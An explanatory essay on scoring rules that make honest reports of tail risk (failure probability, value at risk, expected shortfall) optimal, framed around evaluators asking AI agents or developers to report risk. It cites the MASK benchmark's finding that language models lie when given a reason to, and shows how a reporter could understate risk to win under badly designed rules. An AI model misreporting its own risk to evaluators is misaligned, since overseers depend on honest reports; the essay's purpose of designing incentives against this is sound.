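# Scoring AI systems' reports of tail risk so that honesty is incentivized

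## Tail-risk reports and how they are scored

A tail-risk report states how likely rare and severe outcomes are, or how bad they are when they happen. Banks and insurers have produced such reports for decades, and weather services do something similar when they give the chance of a storm. People who build, test or deploy AI systems have reasons to want them too. An evaluator might ask an AI agent how likely it is to delete the wrong files during a long task, or ask a developer how much damage the worst 5% of deployments would do. The reporter is whoever answers, whether a model, an agent or a company.

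The evaluator usually cannot check a tail-risk report directly. A single run ends in harm or it doesn't, and neither result shows that a reported 3% chance of harm was right. The evaluator can, however, announce a rule beforehand that turns the report and the later outcome into a penalty, chosen so that the reporter expects the smallest penalty by stating what it really believes. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, trace this idea to the probabilist Bruno de Finetti in 1937. Glenn Brier, who proposed the best-known rule in 1950, wanted one that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Whether a suitable rule exists depends on the quantity the evaluator asks for.

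### What an evaluator can ask for

The loss Y is a number that measures how much harm one run, task or deployment period caused. The unit could be dollars, hours of repair work or points on a severity scale, as long as everyone agrees on it in advance. For example, an agent's loss might be 0 with probability 0.97, 10 with probability 0.02 and 100 with probability 0.01. A loss of 10 might be a corrupted file that someone restores from a backup, and a loss of 100 might be a corrupted database that had no backup.

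An evaluator could ask for the failure probability, the chance that a defined bad event happens. If any loss above zero counts as a failure, this probability is 3%. The evaluator could instead ask for a quantile. The quantile at level a, known in finance as value at risk, is the smallest loss such that Y is at or below it with probability at least a. At the 95% level it is 0 here, because 97% of runs do no harm.

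Expected shortfall at level a, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst 1 − a share of cases. The worst 5% of this agent's runs consist of the 1% that lose 100, the 2% that lose 10, and a further 2% that lose nothing, so the 95% expected shortfall is

(0.01 × 100 + 0.02 × 10 + 0.02 × 0) / 0.05 = 24.

Finally, the evaluator could ask for the whole distribution, meaning all three losses and their probabilities. The evaluator could then work out the rest, including the mean loss of 1.2.

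The harmless 2% in the expected shortfall is easy to mishandle. A common shortcut is to average every loss at or above the quantile. Because the quantile here is 0, this includes every run and gives the mean, 1.2, which is too low. Averaging only the losses strictly above the quantile gives 40, which is too high. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, define expected shortfall as the average of all the quantiles from level a up to 1, and give an equivalent correction to the shortcut, which here yields 1.2 + 1.2 × (1/0.05 − 1) = 24. The shortcut needs no correction when losses vary continuously, but it fails badly for an agent that usually does no harm, because a large share of the probability is at exactly zero.

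Now suppose the worst loss is 10,000 instead of 100, and nothing else changes.

| Quantity | Worst loss 100 | Worst loss 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 3% | 3% |
| Mean | 1.2 | 100.2 |
| 95% quantile | 0 | 0 |
| 95% expected shortfall | 24 | 2,004 |

Someone who reads only the quantile would think both agents were harmless. At the 99% level, the quantile is 10 in both columns, which still leaves out the event that matters most. This is a standard criticism of value at risk in finance, and Emmer and colleagues list it among the reasons for introducing expected shortfall. The mean increases with the larger loss, but an agent that loses exactly 1.2 on every run would also have a mean of 1.2. Its expected shortfall would be 1.2, compared with 24 for the agent in the example.

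### Penalties that favour the honest answer

A scoring function S(x, y) assigns a penalty to a reported number x given an observed outcome y. Lower scores are better throughout. (*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, so its inequalities point the other way, and much of the finance literature counts losses as negative numbers.) A scoring function is strictly consistent for a quantity if the expected penalty is lowest only at the quantity's true value. A quantity is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. These definitions follow *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010), which also proves that expected shortfall, unlike the mean and the quantiles, is not elicitable.

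Squared error rewards honest reports of the mean. The expected value of (x − Y)² equals the variance of Y plus (x − mean)², and the reporter controls only the second term, which is zero when x is the mean. In the running example, an honest report of 1.2 has an expected penalty of 100.56, and a report of 0 has one of 102. The excess score of a false report is its expected penalty minus that of the true value, which here is 1.44.

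If an evaluator asks for the mean loss but computes the penalty as the absolute error, |x − y|, an honest report can do worse than a report of zero. In this example, reporting the true mean of 1.2 has an expected penalty of about 2.33, while reporting 0 has one of 1.2. This happens because the median minimises expected absolute error, and the median loss is zero. Gneiting showed the same effect in a simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset value. A "statistician" who knew the process and forecast its true conditional mean had an average absolute error of 0.97, compared with 0.96 for a "pessimist" who forecast 0.05 every day. On relative error, the statistician did worse than an "optimist" who always forecast 5. The statistician ranked first only on squared error, whose expected value is minimised by forecasting the mean.

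The pinball loss is the usual score for a quantile at level a. If the outcome y is at or below the report x, the penalty is (1 − a)(x − y); if it is above, the penalty is a(y − x). At the 95% level, the penalty per unit is nineteen times as large for underestimation as for overestimation. Raising the report slightly adds 1 − a per unit to the penalty when the outcome falls below the report and subtracts a per unit when it falls above. These effects balance in expectation where the chance of falling below is exactly a, so the quantile minimizes the expected penalty. The distribution in the running example has a jump at zero, so there is no exact balance, but the true quantile, 0, still has the lowest expected penalty. It is 1.14, compared with 1.34 for a report of 10 and 1.90 for a report of 24, the expected shortfall.

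For a failure probability, code the outcome as 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and that outcome. Say the reporter believes the probability is q. It then expects a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability q and p² otherwise:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q. So honesty is the unique best policy, at least for a reporter that wants a low expected penalty and has no other stake in the answer. This is the same argument as for squared error, because the probability of an event is the mean of a variable that takes the values 0 and 1. With q = 0.03, the expected Brier score is 0.0291 for an honest report and 0.0300 for a report of zero risk, so the incentive to be honest is very small.

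The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to what happened. Its expected value is also lowest at p = q, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more harshly. With natural logarithms, a report of 3% scores 3.51 if the failure occurs and 0.03 if it does not, while a report of zero scores infinity if the failure occurs.

When the reporter states a whole distribution, statisticians speak of a proper scoring rule: one under which stating one's actual belief is optimal. The rule is strictly proper if nothing else does as well. The logarithmic score extends to this case, and so does the continuous ranked probability score. For every threshold x, a reported distribution F implies a probability F(x) that the loss will not exceed x. The evaluator computes the Brier score of that probability and adds the results up over all thresholds:

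∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the observed loss is at most x and 0 otherwise. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the most popular score for real-valued quantities in meteorology.

An evaluator could collect a whole distribution, read off its 95% quantile and apply the pinball loss to that. Gneiting proved that any consistent scoring function yields a proper scoring rule in this way, so an honest report is optimal. But the rule is not strictly proper, because many dishonest reports are also optimal. In the running example, the reporter could change the worst loss from 100 to 10,000, or to 11, without changing the penalty.

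### Measuring a risk and scoring a report of it

An evaluator can still measure expected shortfall directly. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) did this for eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models graded each response for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability, and their grades were combined into one risk score per prompt. Each model's 95% expected shortfall (CVaR) was then roughly the average score of its 45 worst responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest figure, 1.69, and Llama 3.1 405B the highest, 8.40. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher mean than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.46 against 0.45) but a lower tail average (3.50 against 3.78).

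That pair is the only one whose order changes between the two columns, so in this data the tail figure mostly reproduces the ranking by means. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three judges, which is another reason for caution, although the judges did not know which model had written what. Abhishek and colleagues state that their scores are not calibrated probabilities of real-world harm. They also use the shortcut formula, which causes little error if few prompts tie at the quantile but would give 1.2 for the agent in the running example. Elicitability has no bearing on these measurement problems. The evaluator holds all 901 scores and can average the worst twentieth directly, so no one needs an incentive to report honestly.

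An evaluator may instead want to reward or penalise a developer's report, such as a statement that the expected shortfall of next quarter's deployments is 24. A scoring function works on one report and one outcome at a time. A single outcome has no worst twentieth to average, so the evaluator needs a rule whose expected penalty is lowest when the developer reports the true expected shortfall, which is what elicitability requires. Scores are useful when the developer knows something the evaluator doesn't. An evaluator who could rerun the system thousands of times would have little use for the developer's figure.

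When expected shortfall was found not to be elicitable, many people in finance mistakenly concluded that it could not be backtested, meaning that past risk reports could not be statistically tested against the losses that followed. Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, replied that elicitability matters for choosing between models but is irrelevant to testing a single one. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, agreed, but put more weight on comparing models, where elicitability is crucial. A bank's crude model can pass a traditional test even when a better-informed one is available, and only a score suited to the quantity being reported will reliably rank the two.

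### Two meanings of an honest report

People call a report honest when it matches what the reporter believes, but also when it matches the world. The meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished the two in *What is a good forecast?* (1993). He used "consistency" for the match between a forecast and the forecaster's judgment, and "quality" for the match between forecasts and what happened. If the agent in the running example believes its failure probability is 0.1% and says so, the report is consistent in Murphy's sense but wrong by a factor of thirty.

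*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy in language models. It first put each model in a setting that gave it a reason to lie about some fact, then asked about the same fact in neutral terms to establish the model's belief. A statement that contradicted the belief counted as a lie, and a belief that contradicted the facts counted as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of about 0.87 with accuracy and about −0.60 with honesty. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. The questions also concerned checkable facts such as the US poverty rate, whereas a model's belief about its own chance of failure is a probability, which is harder to establish. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a well-informed model is honest.

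Strictly proper scores reward a reporter both for stating what it believes and for having accurate beliefs. Under the Brier score, a reporter with any belief q, however inaccurate, minimizes the penalty it expects by stating q. If the true probability is r, reporting p adds (p − r)² to the expected penalty compared with reporting r, so a reporter that states more accurate beliefs has a lower expected penalty. But the evaluator sees only the total score, so it can't distinguish a model that believes 3% and states 0.1% from one that believes 0.1% and states it.

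A good score also doesn't mean that the stated risks are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Nane and Cooke, who warn that "rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality", imagine two experts who each forecast rain on 1,000 days, giving each of the probabilities 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% on 100 days. For the first expert, it rains on exactly the stated share of days. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with forecasts below 50% and 99% of the days with forecasts above 50%. The second expert's percentages are far off but earn a much better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34 (on a version of the scale that runs to 2, where lower is better). This makes some sense, since the second expert separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly and anyone with the records could correct the percentages. An evaluator who plans to take a stated 5% at face value would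 still want to test calibration separately.

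## Why expected shortfall cannot be scored on its own

Expected shortfall has no strictly consistent scoring function because it fails a condition that every elicitable quantity meets: if two distributions have the same value of the quantity, any mixture of them must have that value too.

### The condition on mixtures

If a coin toss, possibly biased, decides which of two loss distributions a loss is drawn from, the loss follows a mixture of the two. When an elicitable quantity has the same value, t, for both distributions, its value for the mixture must also be t. Statisticians call this property convex level sets, where a level set is the collection of all distributions that share one value of the quantity. Kent Osband proved the result in 1985, in a Berkeley doctoral thesis on incentives for cost forecasting.

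The proof takes only a few lines, as in Ziegel (2013), *Coherence and elicitability*. Let S be a strictly consistent scoring function for the quantity, and let M be the mixture that draws from P with probability w and from Q with probability 1 − w. For any report x,

E_M[S(x, Y)] = w E_P[S(x, Y)] + (1 − w) E_Q[S(x, Y)].

The expected penalty under M, a mixture of P and Q, is the weighted average of the expected penalties under P and Q. Since t is the true value under both P and Q, any other report has a higher expected penalty under each, so t is the unique best report under M. Under a strictly consistent score the best report is the true value, so the quantity must also equal t under M.

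Any mixture of two distributions with mean 5 also has mean 5, so the mean passes the test. The variance fails it because a loss that is always 0 and a loss that is always 10 both have variance 0, but an even mixture of them has variance 25.

### Two deployment conditions

Expected shortfall fails in much the same way. Suppose an agent will work under one of two conditions. Under condition A, a clumsy tool causes a loss of exactly 10 on every run. Under condition B, the tool works well, and the loss is 0 with probability 0.95 and 20 with probability 0.05. The 90% expected shortfall is 10 under both conditions, since under B half of the worst tenth of runs lose 20 and the other half lose nothing.

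Now take a reporter that thinks the two conditions equally likely. It believes that the loss will be 20 with probability 0.025, 10 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.475. The worst tenth consists of all the 20s, topped up with 10s:

(0.025 × 20 + 0.075 × 10) / 0.1 = 12.5.

Suppose someone proposes a strictly consistent scoring function S for expected shortfall. It has to favour a report of 10 over one of 12.5 when A holds for certain, and also when B does:

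S(10, 10) < S(12.5, 10)

0.95 S(10, 0) + 0.05 S(10, 20) < 0.95 S(12.5, 0) + 0.05 S(12.5, 20).

Averaging the two inequalities gives the expected penalties for the unsure reporter, and reporting 10 still has a lower expected penalty than reporting 12.5. But 12.5 is that reporter's honest answer, so S would also have to give 12.5 the lower expected penalty, which is impossible. (A score that assigns the same penalty to every report avoids the contradiction, but it gives no reason to be honest.) Scoring the same report on a thousand runs doesn't help, because the expected total is a thousand times the expected penalty for one run.

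Mixing two risks of 10 produces a risk of 12.5 because pooling changes which runs count as the worst. Suppose we pool 500 runs from each condition. The worst 100 runs are the 25 that lost 20 and 75 of those that lost 10. Taking the worst 50 from each condition separately would include 25 harmless runs from B. In the pool, 25 more runs from A that lost 10 take their place.

A formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, which Davis (2014), in *Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates*, discusses, shows that this effect always goes in the same direction. Expected shortfall at level a is the smallest value, over all cutoffs c, of

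c + E[max(Y − c, 0)] / (1 − a),

and the quantile at level a is a cutoff that attains it. The best cutoff is 10 under A and 0 under B, but the mixture has to have a single cutoff. The best one is 10, which gives 10 under A and 15 under B, or 12.5 on average. A single cutoff can never beat the best cutoff for each condition, so mixing never brings expected shortfall below the average of the separate values. If the two distributions have no quantile at that level in common, mixing pushes it above the average. For scoring, this means that a rule that works for reporters who are sure of the conditions can push unsure ones to understate the risk, here by a fifth.

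### How far the result reaches

The example is a limiting case of the one in Gneiting's proof. Gneiting's theorem also covers finite mixtures of smooth distributions over a bounded range, so even if the spikes at 0, 10 and 20 were smoothed out, no scoring function would incentivize honest reports of expected shortfall on its own.

Expected shortfall can be scored on its own under narrower assumptions about the loss distribution. If everyone knew that losses followed an exponential distribution, the 90% expected shortfall would be about 3.3 times the mean. The evaluator could divide the report by 3.3 to get the implied mean, then score that against the observed loss using squared error. But if a reporter is unsure which of two exponential distributions applies, its forecast is a mixture of the two, which is not exponential, so the multiplier is wrong. An evaluator who wants reporters to express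 uncertainty about deployment conditions can't rule out such mixtures.

Weighting the tail differently does not help either. Ziegel extended the result to every spectral risk measure except the mean. These measures are weighted averages of the quantiles that give worse outcomes at least as much weight as milder ones. Ziegel also considered the broader family of coherent risk measures, which require, among other things, that the risk of two positions together never exceed the sum of their separate risks. The elicitable members of that family are the expectiles. The 95% expectile is the number x for which the average amount by which losses fall short of x is nineteen times the average amount by which they exceed it. For the agent in the running example, whose 95% expected shortfall is 24, the 95% expectile is about 16.3.

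An evaluator could ask for an expectile and score it in a way that rewards honesty, but the number would be hard to explain to anyone who has to act on it. Emmer and colleagues also object that when two losses rise and fall together because of a common cause, expectiles can still make holding both look as if it spreads the risk. They conclude that expectiles do not justify giving up expected shortfall, which seems right for reports that people have to read.

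### The dispute in bank regulation

Osband's thesis did not address expected shortfall. Weber published an example in 2006 in which the level sets of expected shortfall are not convex, as Ziegel notes, but Weber was studying how risk measures behave over time. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the word "elicitable" in 2008. Gneiting then concluded, in a paper published in a journal in 2011, that expected shortfall cannot be scored on its own, and suggested that this might partly explain why so few people had written about evaluating forecasts of it.

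At the time, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, was considering whether to replace value at risk with expected shortfall. In March 2013 the trade magazine *Risk* ran the headline "Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant". That October the Committee still proposed using expected shortfall to set capital requirements, but kept value at risk for the backtests, as Acerbi and Szekely recount. According to *On the asymptotic shape of quantile surfaces* (2026), the European Union is due to enforce the new standard from January 2027.

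The headline was wrong to say that expected shortfall can't be backtested. Acerbi and Szekely built three working tests, and they also had good arguments that backtesting doesn't require elicitability. Variance isn't elicitable either, yet nobody concludes that variance forecasts are untestable. Value at risk is elicitable, but banks had never used that fact to backtest it. They count how often losses exceed the reported figure, which works because each day's loss either exceeds it or doesn't. Research on backtesting expected shortfall continues, for instance in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026).

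Davis also thought that critics had picked the wrong fault. If a forecaster reports the correct quantile every day, the share of losses that exceed it will settle at the right level under almost any process that could generate the losses. Getting a similar result for averages, including expected shortfall, requires much stronger assumptions, because an average can depend heavily on losses larger than any in the data. Davis estimated how fast the tail of weekly losses on the FTSE 100 share index thins out. At that rate, the average loss beyond a high quantile is about 1.7 times the quantile. With a somewhat heavier tail it could be 3 times the quantile, and there are too few extreme weeks on record to tell which is right. This is a real weakness of expected shortfall, and no scoring function would fix it. Emmer and colleagues, who favour the measure, concede that validating it to a given level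 of certainty takes more data than validating value at risk.

The concern about elicitability is still valid when models have to be compared. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, recommend supplementing traditional backtests with comparative ones, which require an elicitable measure and give banks an incentive to be accurate.

A forecaster who reports a 95% quantile each day can pass the usual test, which counts how often losses exceed the report, without knowing anything about the risk. In an example Davis takes from Holzmann and Eulert, the forecaster reports an absurdly high figure on 95 days out of 100 and an absurdly low one on the other five, so losses exceed the report on almost exactly 5% of days. Davis used a score suited to quantiles to compare a version of this strategy with a simple data-driven forecast of the FTSE 100, and the data-driven forecast did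 consistently better.

Comparison matters more than testing for getting honest reports from an AI developer. An incentive works by comparing the reports the developer could make, but a pass mark treats all passing reports the same. Acerbi and Szekely's tests, like the earlier Basel test, are also designed to detect only understated risk, so a developer that only wanted to pass could double its estimate.

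### When the quantile is already known

The mixture problem disappears when all the distributions under consideration share the same known quantile, because one cutoff is then best for all of them. Emmer and colleagues therefore call expected shortfall conditionally elicitable, meaning that it becomes elicitable once the quantile, which is itself elicitable, is fixed.

Expected shortfall can be forecast in two steps. The forecaster first finds the quantile, c, using the pinball loss, and then treats c as a constant. If losses vary continuously, expected shortfall is the mean of the losses at or above c, so squared error on the runs with those losses is a suitable score, as it is for any other mean.

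For an agent that usually does no harm, this version fails for the same reason as the shortcut formula. With c = 0 it would elicit the overall mean of 1.2. The evaluator can instead compute c + max(Y − c, 0)/(1 − a) for every run and score the report by its squared error against that value. The mean of this value is the expected shortfall when c is the true quantile, by the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. In the running example the value is 20 times the loss, so its mean is 24, which is the correct expected shortfall. If c is wrong, the elicited figure can be too high but never too low.

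Emmer and colleagues warn that checking the two components separately does not necessarily identify the best forecasting model. A more basic problem for incentives is that an evaluator who doesn't know the quantile has to ask the reporter for it, and the reporter can then influence which runs count.

### Letting the reporter choose the cutoff

A tempting rule is to ask for a cutoff and an expected shortfall, then charge squared error only on runs whose loss is above the cutoff. Take the running example at the 97% level, where the quantile is 0 and the expected shortfall is 40, the average of the 3% of runs that do harm. The honest report has an expected penalty of

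0.02 × (40 − 10)² + 0.01 × (40 − 100)² = 54.

A reporter that states 100 for both the cutoff and the expected shortfall receives no penalty, because no loss is above 100. Averaging the penalty over only the scored runs doesn't fix this, because the reporter can then state a cutoff of 10 and an expected shortfall of 100. Only the runs that lose 100 would count, and its error on them would be zero.

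Gneiting proved that an evaluator can safely weight a score by the outcome, as long as everyone understands that this changes the quantity being elicited. Weights that depend on the report have no such general guarantee. In the running example, dividing squared error by the square of the report moves the best report from the mean of 1.2 to 85. A cutoff chosen by the reporter is also a weight of this kind, since it multiplies some penalties by one and the rest by zero. If the evaluator fixes the cutoff in advance, the rule rewards honest reports of the average loss beyond that cutoff, which is the expected shortfall only if the cutoff happens to be right.

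Adding the pinball loss for the cutoff does not fix the problem. In the example, the honest report's expected penalty becomes about 55.2, while stating 100 for both numbers gets a penalty of only 3.0. Giving the squared error less weight would narrow the gap, but no positive weight makes the rule reliable. When losses vary continuously, the expected pinball loss is flat at its minimum, so raising the cutoff by a small amount d above the true quantile raises that loss by an amount proportional to d². It also removes the squared error on runs whose losses fall between the true quantile and the raised cutoff, which lowers the expected penalty by an amount proportional to d. For a small enough d the reduction is larger than the increase, so the reporter can always gain by stating a cutoff slightly above the true quantile. A workable score has to evaluate the cutoff and the expected shortfall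 jointly in a way that removes this gain, and Fissler and colleagues showed that such scores exist.

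## Scoring expected shortfall together with a quantile

An evaluator who wants an honest expected shortfall can ask for two numbers, the quantile v and the expected shortfall e at the same level a, and compute a single penalty from both. If losses are never negative, this penalty works:

S(v, e, y) = log e + (v + max(y − v, 0) / (1 − a)) / e,

where log is the natural logarithm. The expected penalty is lowest when v is the true quantile and e is the true expected shortfall. The penalty looks arbitrary, but it follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for expected shortfall.

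### Expected shortfall as a minimum

By that formula, expected shortfall is the lowest value, over all cutoffs v, of

A(v) = v + E[max(Y − v, 0)] / (1 − a).

and the quantile attains it.

Raising v by a small amount d increases the first term by d and reduces the second by about d × P(Y > v)/(1 − a), because each loss above v then exceeds the cutoff by d less. The reduction is larger while more than a 1 − a share of runs lose more than v, so A falls until v reaches the a-quantile and rises after that.

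When v is the quantile, every run in the worst 1 − a share loses at least v. Dividing the expected excess by 1 − a gives the average amount by which those runs' losses exceed v, so adding v gives their average loss, which is the expected shortfall. This holds even if losses don't vary continuously.

In the running example (losses of 0, 10 and 100 with probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01), at the 95% level,

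A(0) = 0 + 1.2 / 0.05 = 24

A(10) = 10 + 0.01 × 90 / 0.05 = 28

A(100) = 100 + 0 = 100.

A(v) is lowest at a cutoff of 0, where it equals 24. A(v) also equals the expected pinball loss of v divided by 1 − a, plus the mean loss. A report of 0 has an expected pinball loss of 1.14, which gives the same value, 1.14/0.05 + 1.2 = 24. So expected shortfall is the lowest possible expected pinball loss divided by 1 − a, plus the mean loss.

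### From the minimum to a penalty

Take the cutoff v as given for now. After each run the evaluator can compute

Z = v + max(y − v, 0) / (1 − a),

whose mean is A(v). Scoring e against Z is then a matter of eliciting a mean. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, gives a short proof that every strictly convex function yields a strictly consistent score for the mean. The function −log yields log e + Z/e, up to a constant, for quantities with a positive mean. The expected penalty is

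log e + A(v) / e,

and its slope in e is (e − A(v))/e². The penalty falls as e rises towards A(v) and grows again beyond it, so the best report is e = A(v).

The reporter also chooses v. With the best e for each v, the expected penalty is 1 + log A(v). The logarithm is increasing, so the expected penalty is smallest where A(v) is smallest. This happens when v is the true quantile, and the best e is then the true expected shortfall.

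Squared error also elicits means, but it fails at this last step. For a given v, the lowest expected value of (e − Z)² is the variance of Z, which the reporter can reduce by choosing v badly. At v = 100, Z equals 100 on every run and the variance is zero. The same trick defeated the rule at the end of the previous section. Under the logarithmic penalty, stating 100 for both numbers gives an expected penalty of 1 + log 100 = 5.61, compared with 1 + log 24 = 4.18 for the honest report. Raising the cutoff slightly doesn't reduce the expected penalty either, because v affects it only through A(v), which is already at its lowest.

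### The running example, scored

The honest report is (0, 24). A report of (0, 12) gets the quantile right but halves the expected shortfall. With v = 0 and a = 0.95, the penalty for each report is log e + 20y/e.

| Loss | Probability | Penalty for (0, 24) | Penalty for (0, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 3.178 | 2.485 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 11.511 | 19.152 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 86.511 | 169.152 |
| Expected | | 4.178 | 4.485 |

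The honest report's expected penalty is lower by 0.307. But the understated report receives a lower penalty whenever the agent does no harm, which is 97% of the time.

The understated report often keeps that advantage over a whole evaluation. Over 50 runs, it starts 50 × (log 24 − log 12) = 34.7 points ahead, and each unit of loss reduces its lead by 20/12 − 20/24 = 0.833 points. The honest report overtakes it only if losses total more than 34.7/0.833 = 41.6, which takes at least one loss of 100 or five losses of 10. The chance of no loss of 100 in 50 runs is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. After subtracting the small chance of five or more losses of 10, the report that states half the true risk gets the better total in 60.3% of 50-run evaluations. This falls to about 22% with 500 runs and 12% with 1,000.

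This doesn't contradict strict consistency, which concerns expected penalties. The understated report usually gets a slightly lower penalty but sometimes a much higher one, since a single loss of 100 adds 83 points to its disadvantage. The evaluator has to make what the reporter gains or loses proportional to the score, because a prize for the lowest total would favour understatement in most 50-run contests.

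Overstating the expected shortfall by a given factor also raises the expected penalty less than understating it by the same factor. Doubling the reported figure to 48 adds 0.193, while halving it adds 0.307. For a tenfold error, overstatement adds 1.40 and understatement adds 6.70. This asymmetry gives an honest but unsure reporter no reason to shade its answer upwards, because the honest answer still minimizes its expected penalty given everything it believes.

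### The Fissler–Ziegel class

The logarithmic penalty belongs to a large family. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that the quantile and the expected shortfall are jointly elicitable and worked out which scoring functions do the job. In the sign convention used here, and after dividing by 1 − a, their scores have the form

S(v, e, y) = G1(v) + max(G1(y) − G1(v), 0) / (1 − a) + H(e) + G2(e) × (Z − e),

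where Z is the quantity defined above and G2 is the slope of H. Setting G1 = 0 and H(e) = log e gives the logarithmic penalty, minus a constant of 1.

The terms with G1 depend only on the reported quantile. They form an ordinary quantile score, which is consistent whenever G1 is an increasing function. Including them, for instance with G1(v) = v, increases the penalty for errors in the quantile. The evaluator can leave them out by setting G1 to zero. Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017), in *Murphy Diagrams*, recommend this when the expected shortfall is what matters, because the terms put unnecessary weight on the quantile.

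G2 determines how heavily the score penalises errors in the expected shortfall at different sizes. H has to be strictly increasing and strictly concave, so G2 is positive and gets smaller as e grows. These two requirements correspond to the two steps of the derivation. A concave curve lies below its tangents, so

H(A(v)) ≤ H(e) + G2(e) × (A(v) − e),

with equality only at e = A(v). The right-hand side is the expected penalty without the G1 terms, so the best e is A(v). The penalty that remains is H(A(v)), and because H is increasing, the reporter again wants the smallest A(v).

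No choice of G1 and G2 separates the score into one part for the quantile and another for the expected shortfall. Fissler and colleagues point out that this reflects the fact that expected shortfall can't be scored alone. Fissler and Ziegel showed that Osband's thesis was wrong to state that any score for a group of quantities that includes a quantile must split in this way. Expected shortfall and the quantile are also a counterexample to Frongillo and Kash's conjecture that a non-elicitable quantity can only be scored alongside others if the whole group is a relabelling of elicitable ones. The mean and variance are such a relabelling, since they carry the same information as the averages of Y and Y².

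The theorem has conditions, and some of them matter for AI agents:

- The mean loss has to be finite. Otherwise the expected shortfall may be infinite and there is nothing to report.
- The quantile has to be unique for the honest pair to be the only best report. In the running example it is unique at the 95% level but not at 97%, where any number from 0 to 10 is a valid quantile. A(v) is then 40 over that whole range. The reporter can state any of those quantiles without penalty, but 40 is still the only optimal expected shortfall.
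- The logarithmic penalty needs a positive expected shortfall. An agent that never does any harm has an expected shortfall of zero, and a reporter who is certain of this can lower its penalty without limit by stating ever smaller values of e. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a constant, such as 1, to every loss before scoring and to both reported numbers.

Acerbi and Szekely had earlier proposed a score for the pair that requires a stricter condition. Their score contains a constant W and works only if the expected shortfall is less than W times the quantile. Nolde and Ziegel object that in practice nobody can say how large W should be. For an agent that usually does no harm, no W is large enough, because the quantile is zero and the expected shortfall is positive.

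The logarithmic member is a sensible default because switching from dollars to cents changes every penalty by the same constant, which leaves the differences between reporters unchanged. Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017), in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*, proved that when the quantile and the expected shortfall are both strictly positive, no other member has this property, apart from rescaled or shifted copies. They also fitted forecasting models to daily returns on four stock indices by minimising this score, and the forecasts beat those from standard volatility models and rolling windows. If the quantile can be zero, as in the running example, the logarithmic member is no longer the only one with this property, but the score remains valid.

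### What a wrong quantile does

Suppose the reporter in the running example states a quantile of 10 when the true quantile is 0. It then minimizes its expected penalty by reporting an expected shortfall of A(10) = 28 instead of the true value, 24. The expected penalty is 4.332 for the pair (10, 28) and 4.345 for (10, 24). An evaluator who reads only e may therefore be reading a number that the reporter adjusted to fit a mistaken v.

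The adjustment is always upwards, and Nolde and Ziegel give a bound on its size. If q is the true quantile and F(v) is the chance that the loss is at most v, then

0 ≤ A(v) − A(q) ≤ (q − v) × (a − F(v)) / (1 − a).

With v = 10 the bound is (−10) × (−0.04)/0.05 = 8, and the actual increase is 4. The bound multiplies the error in the quantile by the error in its coverage. When losses vary continuously, the two errors shrink together, so halving a small error in the quantile cuts the bound to about a quarter. Reporters who get the quantile roughly right therefore lose very little. Large errors matter more. For example, a reporter who puts the quantile at 50 would do best to state an expected shortfall of 60.

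### Valid scores that disagree

Every strictly consistent score ranks the honest, fully informed report first. The scores need not agree about the rest. Nolde and Ziegel also use a member with H(e) = √e, which can be written as

(e + Z) / (2√e).

Compare it with the logarithmic member on three reports in the running example, all with the correct quantile.

| Report | Expected logarithmic penalty | Expected square-root penalty |
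|---|---|---|
| (0, 24) | 4.178 | 4.899 |
| (0, 12) | 4.485 | 5.196 |
| (0, 50) | 4.392 | 5.233 |

The reporter who roughly doubles the risk ranks higher under the logarithmic score, while the one who halves it ranks higher under the square-root score. These rankings are based on exact expected values, so more runs won't resolve the disagreement.

Ziegel and colleagues break the scores into simple pieces, each with a threshold t. The penalty is Z − t if the reported expected shortfall is at most t, and zero otherwise. They also add a term that does not depend on the report. Each piece can be pictured as scoring the decision of an evaluator who approves a deployment only if the reported expected shortfall is at most t. With the correct quantile, the average penalty for approving is 24 − t, so approval is the right decision exactly when t is 24 or more.

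A report of 12 leads to a wrong approval for thresholds t between 12 and 24, with an expected loss of 24 − t. A report of 50 leads to a wrong refusal for thresholds between 24 and 50, where the evaluator forgoes t − 24. Every score in the class without the G1 terms is a weighted sum of these losses across thresholds, and choosing a score means choosing the weights. The logarithmic score gives threshold t a weight of 1/t², and the square-root score gives it 1/(4t^1.5), which declines more slowly. The logarithmic score therefore puts relatively more weight on low thresholds, where understated reports lead to wrong approvals.

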